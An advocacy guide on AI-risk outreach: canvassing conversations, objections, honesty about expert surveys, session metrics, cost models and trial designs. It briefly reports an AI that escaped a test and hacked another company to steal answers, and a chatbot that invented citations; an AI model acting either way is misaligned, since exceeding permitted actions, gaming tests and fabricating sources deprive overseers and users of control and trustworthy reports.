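Joan, a retired maths teacher, is standing beside a table on a campus when Pete, a nursing student, stops to read the sign. She asks if he has five minutes and says she'd like to hear what he thinks, whatever it is. Then she asks him how likely he thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 10, that AI will one day get out of human control and kill everyone.

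"Two," Pete says. "It's a bit science fiction." Joan agrees that it sounds that way and asks why he said two and not zero. He says the companies are in a hurry, and he doesn't trust people in a hurry. When she asks why he didn't go higher, he says it's only a computer and somebody would turn it off.

"I thought so too," says Joan. "I taught maths for thirty years, and computers did what I told them. Then in July OpenAI admitted that its AI had got out of a test and hacked another company to steal the answers. They'd told it to hack things and switched off some of the safeguards, but nobody told it to attack that company, and they took days to notice. My granddaughter's four, and I kept thinking about it."

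Joan asks Pete whether he has ever had to rely on a machine that nobody around him really understood. He tells her about a monitor on a ward where he trained. It gave so many false alarms that the staff had stopped looking up, and one night the alarm was real. The patient was all right. Joan asks what they should have done. "Taken it off the ward until somebody fixed it," he says. She asks whether that has anything to do with AI or whether AI is different. Pete thinks about it and says it does have something to do with AI, but AI is also different because the monitor wasn't trying to get round the staff.

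"So how likely do you think it is?" he asks. Joan says she doesn't know and doesn't think anyone does. "They asked a lot of AI researchers in 2023, and the middle answer was 5 per cent. Some famous ones say it's basically zero. I'd say higher than 5, but that's just me."

Pete says that if America stops, China will build it. Joan says that's why she wants an agreement that covers both countries and includes inspections. She adds that she can't promise China would sign. "Well, there's nothing I can do about it," he says. "Not much by yourself," says Joan. "But some of us are writing to our representatives on Tuesday at seven, in the library. It takes an hour." She asks where he'd put himself now. "Three, maybe. I still think somebody would turn it off." Joan says that's fair, gives him a leaflet with the date on it and lets him catch his bus.

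### Where deep canvassing fits

Asking for a rating and then listening suits this subject. Joan learns in under a minute that Pete distrusts the companies and thinks AI can be switched off, so she doesn't need to tell him that companies are reckless. Asking why he didn't choose a lower number gets him to state his own reasons for worrying, a technique counsellors use in motivational interviewing. Samin (2025), in *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, describes a similar habit from conversations with everyone from Uber drivers to politicians' staff. He listens to people's questions to learn what information they are missing, and supplies only that.

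The personal story is much harder to adapt, because nobody has lived through extinction. Pete's story about the monitor shows how people come to ignore warnings, but it isn't evidence about what a far more capable AI would do. Pete notices this himself, and Joan is right to let his objection stand. A volunteer who pretended the story settled the question would be using it to bypass his judgement.

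Joan also needs more facts than a deep canvasser does. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined arguments about AI that leading optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and concluded that the two sides mostly disagree about causes and forecasts rather than morals. Pete needs a reason to doubt that people would notice the problem and turn the system off in time, rather than more compassion for anyone.

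Experiments on conspiracy theories offer some support for relying on facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the instructions given to a chatbot that argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The chatbot did much worse when told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Every other version very probably kept at least half of the original effect, including one that cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, or from about eight minutes of speech to four. However, people may take facts from a chatbot differently than from a stranger with a clipboard. The chatbot was also trying to talk people out of a frightening belief, while Joan wants Pete to adopt one.

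Facts may also do less to get people to act than to change their attitudes. In recent experiments on persuasion by chatbots, information seemed to explain changes in attitudes but not in behaviour such as signing a petition, and there was no sign that the sizes of the two effects were related. If the same is true of conversations between people, Joan's invitation to the library needs as much preparation as her argument.

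### Three common objections

Joan meets each of these objections briefly, as a volunteer would have to. If the listener has time, each one deserves a fuller answer.

**"It's science fiction."** The Bores volunteer has a quick reply about Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. He says it was fiction because nobody would give control of nuclear weapons to a program they didn't understand. Nobody doubted that such programs could exist, and companies are now building them. The reply is memorable, but a listener could easily think it means that AI now controls nuclear weapons. It is safer to admit the resemblance and describe something that has happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The sceptical forecasters asked for demonstrations of this general kind. A volunteer should add that the incident doesn't settle whether a later system could cause extinction.

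**"China will build it."** Several people in the New York and New Jersey interviews were worried about AI but opposed treaties because they didn't trust other countries or politicians. The main reply is that the proposal is for countries to stop together. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes how Canadian MPs and senators from several parties called for an international ban based on the principle of "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union. A volunteer can add that a system nobody can control would be as dangerous to the Chinese government as to anyone else.

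That second point only works if China's leaders believe it, because a rival who thinks it can control the system has good reason to go ahead. No such treaty exists, and nobody has shown that inspectors could enforce one. Volunteers can honestly argue that an agreement is worth attempting because the alternative is a race, but a listener who thinks China would cheat holds a reasonable position. One man in the interviews was certain that rogue actors would build powerful AI regardless of the law. The interviewer pointed out that a ban would slow them down, because the work takes a lot of money and many developers, but he called that irrelevant. At that point it is better to thank the person and move on.

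**"Nothing can be done."** *existential ai safety needs an effective social movement* describes an advocate's first meeting with a politician's staff member, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The advocate found this hard to believe, given how badly AI was polling, but later realised that worried people mostly don't write to anyone. If an office really has heard from nobody, the first few letters will stand out. One staff member's remark is weak evidence about other offices and may be out of date, but anyone can ask their own representative's office how many letters it has had. The Canadian statement also shows that some elected politicians have already endorsed an international ban. The ban hasn't become law, and volunteers shouldn't suggest that it is about to.

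### Being honest about uncertainty

Volunteers can easily exaggerate what experts believe. In the 2023 survey that Joan mentions, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

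A volunteer can therefore truthfully say that many AI researchers see a real chance of extinction, or that half of those surveyed put the chance of an outcome this bad at 5 per cent or more. It would be false to say that experts expect everyone to die. Volunteers should give the 5 per cent figure to anyone who asks what experts think, even if the leaflet leaves it out.

The same work found that experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This doesn't show that studying AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried are also more likely to take it up. Telling a doubter that the sceptical experts just haven't studied the subject therefore goes beyond the evidence, though some of them may not have.

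A single percentage also doesn't show how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star, and three more might have one. One in six is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, but so is four in six if they ask whether a star could come up. The answers differ because you don't know enough about the die. A volunteer can make the same distinction by saying, "Nobody has shown that this will happen, or that we could stop it."

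Persuading people is not evidence that a volunteer is right. In the experiments for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. The chatbot could talk people into false beliefs, so the researchers corrected its false claims afterwards. At Harvard, people who had known only a little about AI risk became more confident in their estimates as well as more worried, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour with a persuasive speaker who was wrong could produce the same confidence, so volunteers should point newly convinced listeners to a good critic as well as to the next meeting.

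### A chatbot and its invented citations

Samin also tried to automate these conversations with a chatbot that answers people's objections to the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone. It asks users to rate how helpful its replies are, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". In October 2025, the median of 24 ratings was 5 and the average was 4.46. At least one person gave a zero because they were already convinced.

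These ratings are very weak evidence about whether the conversations persuaded anyone. They come only from people who chose to respond, and nobody asked those people for their opinion beforehand. The scale also combines helpfulness with a change of mind, and the same rating could come from someone who learned something or someone who just enjoyed the conversation.

A critic later posted on a forum part of a conversation in which the chatbot had attributed a figure of 69 per cent and a quotation to a research paper. Neither was in the paper, and the links didn't work. The critic called it a "lying propaganda bot". Its maker conceded that it had made up a number and that it invented links, which a notice on the page warned about. But he argued that real surveys had similar figures, and that the critic had left out passages where the chatbot said plainly that most researchers don't expect AI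 to kill everyone. He added that nearly all its conversations were about arguments, which he said it handled well.

The maker's defence answers the charge of lying, since the chatbot often volunteered facts that hurt its own case, but it doesn't excuse the nonexistent citations. Someone who checks one reference and finds that it doesn't exist will reasonably doubt everything else, including the sound arguments, and may remember the episode as proof that people worried about AI make things up. Volunteers who prepare with a chatbot should open every source before repeating it, and should also check any number they only half remember. If they can't check a number during a conversation, they lose nothing by saying "I'd have to look that up."

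### When people are frightened

Some people who come to a table are already afraid. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports on parents who worry that AI could end humanity before their children grow up. One parent, Molly Kinder, came across the warnings while walking home. A couple of people in New York and New Jersey told the interviewer that they feared for their own lives or their children's. A volunteer can't tell by looking which passers-by feel this way, and those who do no longer see "AI could kill everyone" on a sign as an interesting claim to debate.

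The Bores volunteer thought that people would lose motivation if the conversation was about how everyone will die soon. He hadn't measured this, but his advice is easy to follow. There is no reason to alarm someone further once they are worried. A volunteer can stop arguing, say that nobody knows how likely extinction is and that many experts think it improbable, and ask what worries the person most. The cyclist's interviews suggest that the answer may be about work or feeling useless. Volunteers shouldn't promise that everything will be fine, because they don't know that.

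The campaigner then needs to offer something small enough to finish. A frightened person can write one letter at the table, or come to a meeting of people who share the worry and are acting on it. Larger commitments can wait. Humans in Control wants volunteers who can give time regularly and take charge of programmes, which suits someone who has been thinking about AI for months. One person who looked into the Torchbearer Community backed out on learning that members had to report regularly on their work and attend a video call every two weeks. A defender of the group replied that easy sign-ups attract people who make promises and disappear. Strict requirements are sensible for choosing organisers, but they are a poor way to greet someone who has just learned about the risk and is frightened.

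Groups should also decide in advance what to do if someone is very distressed. Volunteers aren't counsellors, and if a person can't sleep or talks about harming herself, getting her to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line matters more than involving her in the campaign. On a campus, the card with the volunteers' script can include the student counselling service's number. With children, it is better to talk about the group's work only in general terms and leave discussion of extinction to their parents.

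## Measuring results and working out the cost

PauseAI tells volunteers where to stand, what to say and how to film it, but its flyering and tabling guides don't ask them to write anything down. No PauseAI group appears to have published totals from a session. PauseAI SF's event notice *PauseAI Farmers Market Flyering* lists four people going to San Francisco's Ferry Building to hand out flyers and collect petition signatures, but doesn't include a signature count. In the discussion under *existential ai safety needs an effective social movement*, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia wrote that the group's measures were vaguer than those in an ordinary IT job, and that it was still setting up ways to track which actions work.

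### What to write down

Six counts are enough for most sessions, and two volunteers can fill them in before they pack up the table, apart from the last.

| Count | How to get it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Add up each volunteer's time, including travel and setting up | Whether the time was well spent |
| People approached | Tally them for ten minutes in each hour and multiply by six | Who read the sign and kept away |
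| Leaflets taken | Count the pile before and after, and subtract any picked up off the ground | Whether anyone read them |
| Conversations | Agree on a minimum length first, such as two minutes | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Sign-ups | Count the completed forms | Whether people were interested or polite |
| People who later attend | Ask every newcomer at meetings how they heard of the group | Whether they would have come anyway |

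The number of leaflets people take depends heavily on the crowd. Greig describes a music festival in San Diego where about 90 per cent of the people offered a vegan leaflet took one, and a shopping street in Miami Beach where only about half did. The festival leafleters each gave away roughly 370 leaflets an hour, while four people at a college in Philadelphia, working in the rain, each gave away about 210. Differences in how many leaflets volunteers hand out will therefore mostly reflect where they were working.

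"Conversation" needs a definition because people count conversations differently. *Mode 3* defines a "meaningful" conversation as one that lasts 30 seconds or more, barely long enough for a volunteer to explain why she is there. A group that counts only conversations of at least two minutes will report far fewer, even if its table is just as busy.

Sign-ups are easy to inflate. *Guide to Tabling*, written for effective altruism groups at universities, says a table will get 20 to 25 an hour. One organiser at the University of Pennsylvania offered passers-by a free cookie, then told them they would have to hear a short talk and join the mailing list first. He estimated that three-quarters wanted the cookie and nine-tenths of those agreed. Many of those students presumably joined the list mainly to get the cookie.

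Targets can also change how volunteers behave. *Optimizing Activities Fairs* advises spending no more than 60 seconds on each person at a busy fair, to collect as many email addresses as possible. That makes sense if the group follows up well, but an AI group that judges its volunteers by sign-ups gives them a reason to cut short the conversations it sent them out to have. A sign-up also doesn't show what the person cares about. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

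Later attendance is the most useful of the six counts and the easiest to neglect, because it can't be counted until weeks after the session. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe how little of the interest in their University of British Columbia group turned into work. They received 58 applications for their first introductory course and accepted 32 people, but only one participant wanted to lead a group the following term. When they invited participants to do a project over the reading break, nobody did, and two people came to a second project event just before exams.

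It also helps to note the place, the weather, who staffed the table and anything in the news. Hourly sign-ups at the Pennsylvania table more than doubled when one particularly sociable student was there, and a group that didn't know this might have credited the increase to a new banner.

### Why ratings at the table flatter the volunteer

Deep canvassers have good reasons to ask people to rate their worry before and after a conversation, but comparing the two ratings tends to overstate how much the volunteer persuaded them. Social desirability bias raises the second rating, and only people who stayed for the whole conversation give one.

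Suppose 40 people stop at a table and give an average rating of 4 out of 10. Thirty stay to the end, and their average rises from 4 to 5, so the volunteer records a gain of one point. The ten who left early were irritated and would have averaged 3.5 if asked again. If half the gain among the other thirty was politeness, the average change across all 40 people is a gain of a quarter of a point. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

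Anonymity makes people less likely to answer out of politeness, but it doesn't correct for differences in who answers. *Demystifying AI Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how British science centres used postcards to question participants before and after AI events, and a campus group could do the same by collecting the cards in a closed box. Lucy and Josh used anonymous ratings to ask whether people on their course intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty-two people answered after the first session and 16 after the seventh. The answers differed little between the two sessions, and even that difference might reflect who had stopped coming.

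Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* reports that over 40 per cent of citizens increased their support for renewable energy during a canvass of Trail, a smelting town in British Columbia. To learn how much the conversations contributed to that increase, the campaign would need the same figure for similar residents who weren't canvassed.

The first rating is still worth keeping. Over a term, a group can use it to learn how worried people already are when they stop to talk, which helps the group decide whether to spend its time on argument or on invitations.

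### What one session might cost

If two volunteers staff a campus table for three hours, their six hours of work cost $90 at $15 an hour, the rate Haile and colleagues used for leafleters. The table below gives pessimistic, middle and optimistic assumptions for everything else. All are guesses, though some have a little evidence behind them.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
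| Printing 100 leaflets | $100 | $30 | $10 | PauseAI's $1 a page for colour; cheaper printing for the rest |
| Conversations per hour at the table | 3 | 6 | 12 | No published figures for AI |
| Conversations that change a view | 2% | 5% | 10% | Below the 13 points in a chatbot experiment |
| Changes that last three months | 20% | 40% | 80% | About 40% lasted five weeks in that experiment |
| Conversations that lead to a sign-up | 10% | 20% | 30% | About a quarter of voters at one effective altruism stall |
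| Sign-ups who become active | 1% | 3% | 10% | One new group leader from 32 places at British Columbia |

*A changed view means one that would not have changed without the conversation.*

In the middle case, the session costs $120 and produces 18 conversations. Five per cent of those change someone's view, which gives 0.9 changed views, and 40 per cent of these, or 0.36, last three months. Dividing $120 by 0.36 gives $333 for each lasting change. The conversations also produce 3.6 sign-ups, of whom 3 per cent, or 0.11, become active volunteers, so the group would need about nine sessions to find one.

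| Result of one session | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $190 | $120 | $100 |
| Views still changed after three months | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Cost per lasting change | $5,300 | $330 | $35 |
| New active volunteers | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Cost per active volunteer | $21,000 | $1,100 | $93 |

The highest estimate of the cost per lasting change is about 150 times the lowest. The two extremes assume that everything goes right or everything goes wrong at once, so the true cost probably lies well inside the range if the individual guesses are sound. But the guesses may be wrong. If the conversations change nobody's mind, spending more won't produce any lasting change, and if they put people off, the volunteers' work will reduce support.

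Changing one assumption at a time, while holding the others at their middle values, reveals which guesses matter most.

| Assumption varied from low to high | Cost per lasting change | Cost per active volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | $530 to $280 | $1,800 to $930 |
| Conversations per hour | $670 to $170 | $2,200 to $560 |
| Conversations that change a view | $830 to $170 | no effect |
| Changes that last | $670 to $170 | no effect |
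| Conversations that lead to a sign-up | no effect | $2,200 to $740 |
| Sign-ups who become active | no effect | $3,300 to $330 |

For changing minds, the most important figure is the share of conversations that change a view, which a group can learn only from a randomised trial. For recruiting, it is the share of sign-ups who become active, which any chapter can estimate by checking its sign-up list against its attendance three months later. Printing matters least, so a group's time is better spent phoning the people who signed up than negotiating the price of leaflets.

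A recruit at the middle cost of $1,100 has to contribute about 74 hours, valued at the same $15 an hour, before the group recovers its spending. A regular volunteer could do that within months, but someone who stops coming after three meetings will fall far short.

In the model, staffing a table in pairs may also raise the cost of each lasting change. *Lessons from a speed giving game at Uppsala University*, written after its organiser ran a stall alone, guesses that a second person would have drawn in another 15 to 25 per cent. If the figure is 20 per cent, one volunteer would hold 15 conversations for $75, while two would hold 18 for $120, so working alone would cut the cost of a lasting change from $333 to $250. This is one person's guess about one fair, and company and safety are good reasons to bring a friend anyway. A pair could also make up the difference if one of them hands out leaflets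 away from the table.

### How that compares with other campaigns

Published costs are hard to compare because campaigners count different things. Greig estimated the full cost of handing out a vegan leaflet at $0.16 to $1.60, with 90 per cent confidence. This estimate includes travel and other programme costs but leaves out the value of what volunteers could otherwise have done with their time. Leaving volunteers' time out of the table's middle case would cut the cost of a lasting change from $333 to $83.

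Greig knew the cost of a leaflet but couldn't tell whether leafleting reduced the number of farmed animals. The estimated effect ran from 3 fewer animals for each dollar to 10 more. The range extended further towards harm mainly because the pooled trials couldn't rule out a small rise in chicken eating, and even a small rise involves many birds. Greig thought that benefits outside the calculation, such as new activists, probably made leafleting good on balance. An AI group could likewise know exactly what it spent without knowing whether its leaflets help.

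Paid deep canvassing costs much more per conversation than tabling. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, followed Down Home North Carolina, a progressive group that paid canvassers $22 an hour to talk with voters about abortion before the 2024 election. Each knock on a door cost about $4.20. By the end of August, canvassers had knocked on 114,000 doors and held more than 14,500 conversations, or one for every eight doors, at about $33 a conversation. The AI table's middle case is under $7, even with volunteers' time valued at $15 an hour, mainly because people walk up to the table and volunteers don't have to go door to door, though the people who walk up already want to talk.

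One of those canvassers, Melanie Mitchell, knocked on more than 3,000 doors in about four months. By her own estimate, she shifted the views of about 20 people. At $4.20 a door, that is at least $630 per person. Trials give her estimate little support. One trial of canvassing about abortion found no effect. The Assembly describes another, in Maine in 2018, that found strong evidence that canvassing changed people's stated willingness to act, for example by writing to Congress, but was inconclusive about whether it changed their policy views. The true cost of changing someone's view could therefore be far higher.

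People's Action (2020) reported a better return from deep canvassing by telephone. Its callers added 3.1 votes to Joe Biden's margin for every 100 completed conversations, according to a survey about six days later. If conversations at the door worked equally well, Down Home's $33 per conversation would come to about $1,060 per vote of margin. Winning over an opponent's supporter adds two votes to the margin, so the cost per convert could be higher. However, callers tried to reach everyone who had answered two earlier surveys, so conversations were not randomly assigned. People's Action also described its programme as 102 times as effective per person as the average presidential campaign's persuasion. That average effect is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can produce almost any multiple.

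Canvassing can also be compared with advertising. Smith estimated that canvassing for Alex Bores gained between a tenth and a third of a vote an hour. At $15 an hour, that would cost $45 to $150 a vote. Smith also estimated that about $10 million of outside spending in a 2026 Senate primary in Iowa bought votes at $130 to $200 each. Both estimates rest on one volunteer's reading of events, and the Iowa figure assumes that the advertisements caused nearly all of the movement in the polls.

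### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, gives the most explicit calculation. It estimates a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for advertisements. The study compared the chatbot with video messages, not with canvassers.

Both figures start from an experiment on in-state tuition for unauthorised immigrants. The chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. So a "persuaded voter" here means someone who still agrees with a policy after a month, and nobody measured votes.

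For advertisements, the calculation has three steps:

1. People in the study had to watch the video, but viewers at home can ignore it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent.
2. They chose the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05, or one viewer in 2,000.
3. Showing an advertisement 1,000 times cost about $50 late in the 2024 campaign. That is 5 cents a view, and 2,000 views cost $100.

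For the chatbot, the main cost is getting people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on social media advertisements, and 55 people typed at least one message. With computing costs, each conversation came to $3.68. Paying people a dollar each cut this to $2.64, and recruiting them through a survey site cut it to $2.39. Chen and colleagues then assumed that one conversation in 20 would persuade someone, the same rate as in the experiment.

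Chen and colleagues therefore kept 1 per cent of the measured effect for advertisements and 100 per cent for the chatbot. They acknowledge that this choice, on which the ranking depends, may overstate what the chatbot would achieve.

| Share of the measured effect that survives outside the study | Advertisements | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| As published (1% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot) | $100 | $48–74 |
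| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

*Cost per persuaded person. The last two rows apply one discount to both methods.*

Applying the same discount to both may understate the chatbot's effect, since someone who chooses to type a reply is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. Still, an AI group shouldn't conclude from the published figures that conversation is cheaper than advertising. The table's middle case, at $333, already assumes that volunteers persuade 2 per cent of the people they talk to and that the effect lasts three months. Chen and colleagues assumed 5 per cent, with an effect lasting one month. If conversations on a campus had only 14 per cent of that 5-point effect, each lasting change would cost about $950.

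### A trial that several groups could run

A randomised trial could replace the most important guess in the model with a measurement. The plan below is based on canvassing trials but brings people to the volunteers, because recruiting by post is far beyond a volunteer group's means. People's Action, for example, sent letters to 460,000 voters and had 695 conversations.

1. Organisers recruit students for a paid survey about national and campus issues. AI is one subject among a dozen. The consent form explains that some people will also have a ten-minute conversation about one of the issues, and that two more surveys will follow.
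2. Students who are willing come to a table or a booked room. Once a student has sat down, the volunteer opens a sealed envelope that assigns the conversation to AI risk or to a placebo subject, such as whether the campus should ban disposable cups.
3. Each volunteer holds both kinds of conversation, so that the friendliest volunteers don't all end up on one side. Housemates share an assignment, because they will talk to each other.
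4. A week later and again after three months, someone other than the volunteers sends out a survey that covers all dozen issues.
5. After the last survey, the organisers tell everyone what the study was about.

The simplest way to make the groups comparable is to open the envelope only after the student sits down, since everyone in both groups has then agreed to talk. The placebo subject should be unrelated to technology. Costello and colleagues had their chatbot talk about smartphones, which worked for a study of immigration but could easily lead a student to the subject of AI.

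Organisers need to measure only three outcomes. For belief, students in the survey estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For salience, they choose the three issues that matter most to their vote from a list in random order. For action, the survey ends by giving both groups the same links for writing to a representative about any of several issues, and the organisers count completed letters about AI. Before the first conversation, the organisers should publish which outcome is the main one and how they will analyse it, so that they can't pick the most flattering result later.

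They also need to compare the groups by envelope, including people who cut the conversation short, and check that similar numbers in each group answer the later surveys. If the AI conversation annoys some students into ignoring the follow-up, those who answer will look more persuaded than the whole group was. A group working with a university will need approval from the university's ethics board, which will want to know what happens if the conversation frightens someone.

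### How many people the trial needs

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) is a sensible target. The chatbot that talked about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD immediately, and door-to-door conversations on the same subject reduced it by 0.08 SD over several months. If students' estimates of the probability of extinction have an SD of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 SD would raise the average estimate by 2.5 points.

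The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, called 80 per cent power, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting a slightly smaller effect takes many more people. A trial that aimed to detect an effect of 0.08 SD would need about 2,450 people in each group.

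The first survey reduces the number of people needed in each group. If students' first answers correlate 0.8 with their later ones, they predict 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in the later ones. Only the remaining 36 per cent obscures the effect, so each group needs about 565 people instead of 1,570. Answers to a single question about extinction may be less stable. With a correlation of 0.5, each group would need about 1,180 people, which is a reason to combine several questions about belief into one score.

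A low contact rate would undo all of this in a trial without placebo conversations. As in door-to-door trials, the people volunteers failed to reach would dilute the effect. The number of people needed would then rise with the square of the dilution, whereas with a placebo group it would rise only in proportion.

| Share of people reached | People per group without a placebo | People per group with a placebo |
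|---|---|---|
| 100% | 565 | 565 |
| 50% | 2,260 | 1,130 |
| 20% | 14,100 | 2,830 |
| 13%, as at Down Home's doors | 34,900 | 4,440 |

*All figures assume a first survey that correlates 0.8 with the outcome, and that everyone answers the later survey.*

Some people won't answer the later survey. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of 5,198 participants, or 66 per cent, came back after five weeks. At that rate, each group has to start with about 860 people to finish with 565, and more may drop out over three months. The two groups together would need roughly 1,720 conversations. At four an hour, these would take 430 volunteer hours, or about seven sessions by two people in each of ten chapters.

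Paying students $5 for each survey would cost around $20,000. Adding the volunteers' time at $15 an hour brings the total to about $26,000, enough for 220 ordinary sessions in the middle case. The trial is worth that only if the groups involved are prepared to change what they do in response. If the result is near zero, they should stop using tables to change minds, though they might keep them for recruiting.

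Even this trial could miss an effect on action. If 5 per cent of the placebo group write a letter, a trial with 565 people in each group would reliably detect a rise only if about 9 per cent of the other group wrote one. Detecting a rise from 5 to 8 per cent would take more than 1,000 people in each group. The first survey helps little here, since hardly anyone will have written about AI before.

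A single chapter could run a pilot with 50 people in each group to find out whether students turn up and volunteers can keep to the plan. The chapter should not use the pilot to announce whether the conversations worked, because a pilot that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 SD or more, which is larger than almost anything in the canvassing literature.

### A cheaper test for leaflets

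A single group can test two leaflets in a term, at almost no extra cost, if it counts visits to a web page instead of trying to measure belief. *Pitch*, the outline of the AI Outreach Playbook, gives each place and method its own QR code so that organisers can see which one brought people to a page. Two versions of a leaflet can be compared in the same way. One might open with the break-in at Hugging Face and the other with extinction, with different codes leading to the same page.

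The volunteers hand out one version of the leaflet each day. They pair up similar days, such as two Tuesdays in a row, and toss a coin to decide which version goes first. The place, the hours and the volunteers stay the same. At the end of each day, someone records how many people took a leaflet, how many scanned the code and how many signed up for the meeting. Volunteers should either avoid scanning the codes or subtract their own scans from the count.

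Shuffling both versions into one pile would eliminate differences between days. But it would hide any effect of the headline on whether people take the leaflet, and friends walking together would compare their copies.

Ten pairs of days are enough for a simple calculation by hand. If the two versions are equally good, each has an even chance of getting more scans per leaflet in any pair. One of them would win at least nine of the ten pairs only about once in 50 tries, so a group could reasonably act on that result. Eight or more wins would happen about one time in nine, which is too often to rule out luck. The group also needs to hand out enough leaflets. If 2 per cent of people scan one version and 4 per cent scan the other, detecting the difference takes around 1,100 leaflets of each, or about 110 a day over the 20 days.

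Smaller counts can still guide spending decisions. In an example from *Pitch*, a sponsor might send a booth team more materials after two events with 50 scans in total and 10 "conversions", meaning whatever action the sponsor has chosen. Ten is too few to rank one team above another, because a team whose long-run average is anywhere from about 5 to 18 could get 10 by chance.

QR code scans measure curiosity, and the leaflet with the most scans may not bring the most people to meetings. To test whether leaflets raise attendance, a chapter could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to hand them out that week, then count the newcomers. With one or two newcomers a week, it would take most of a year to see a difference.
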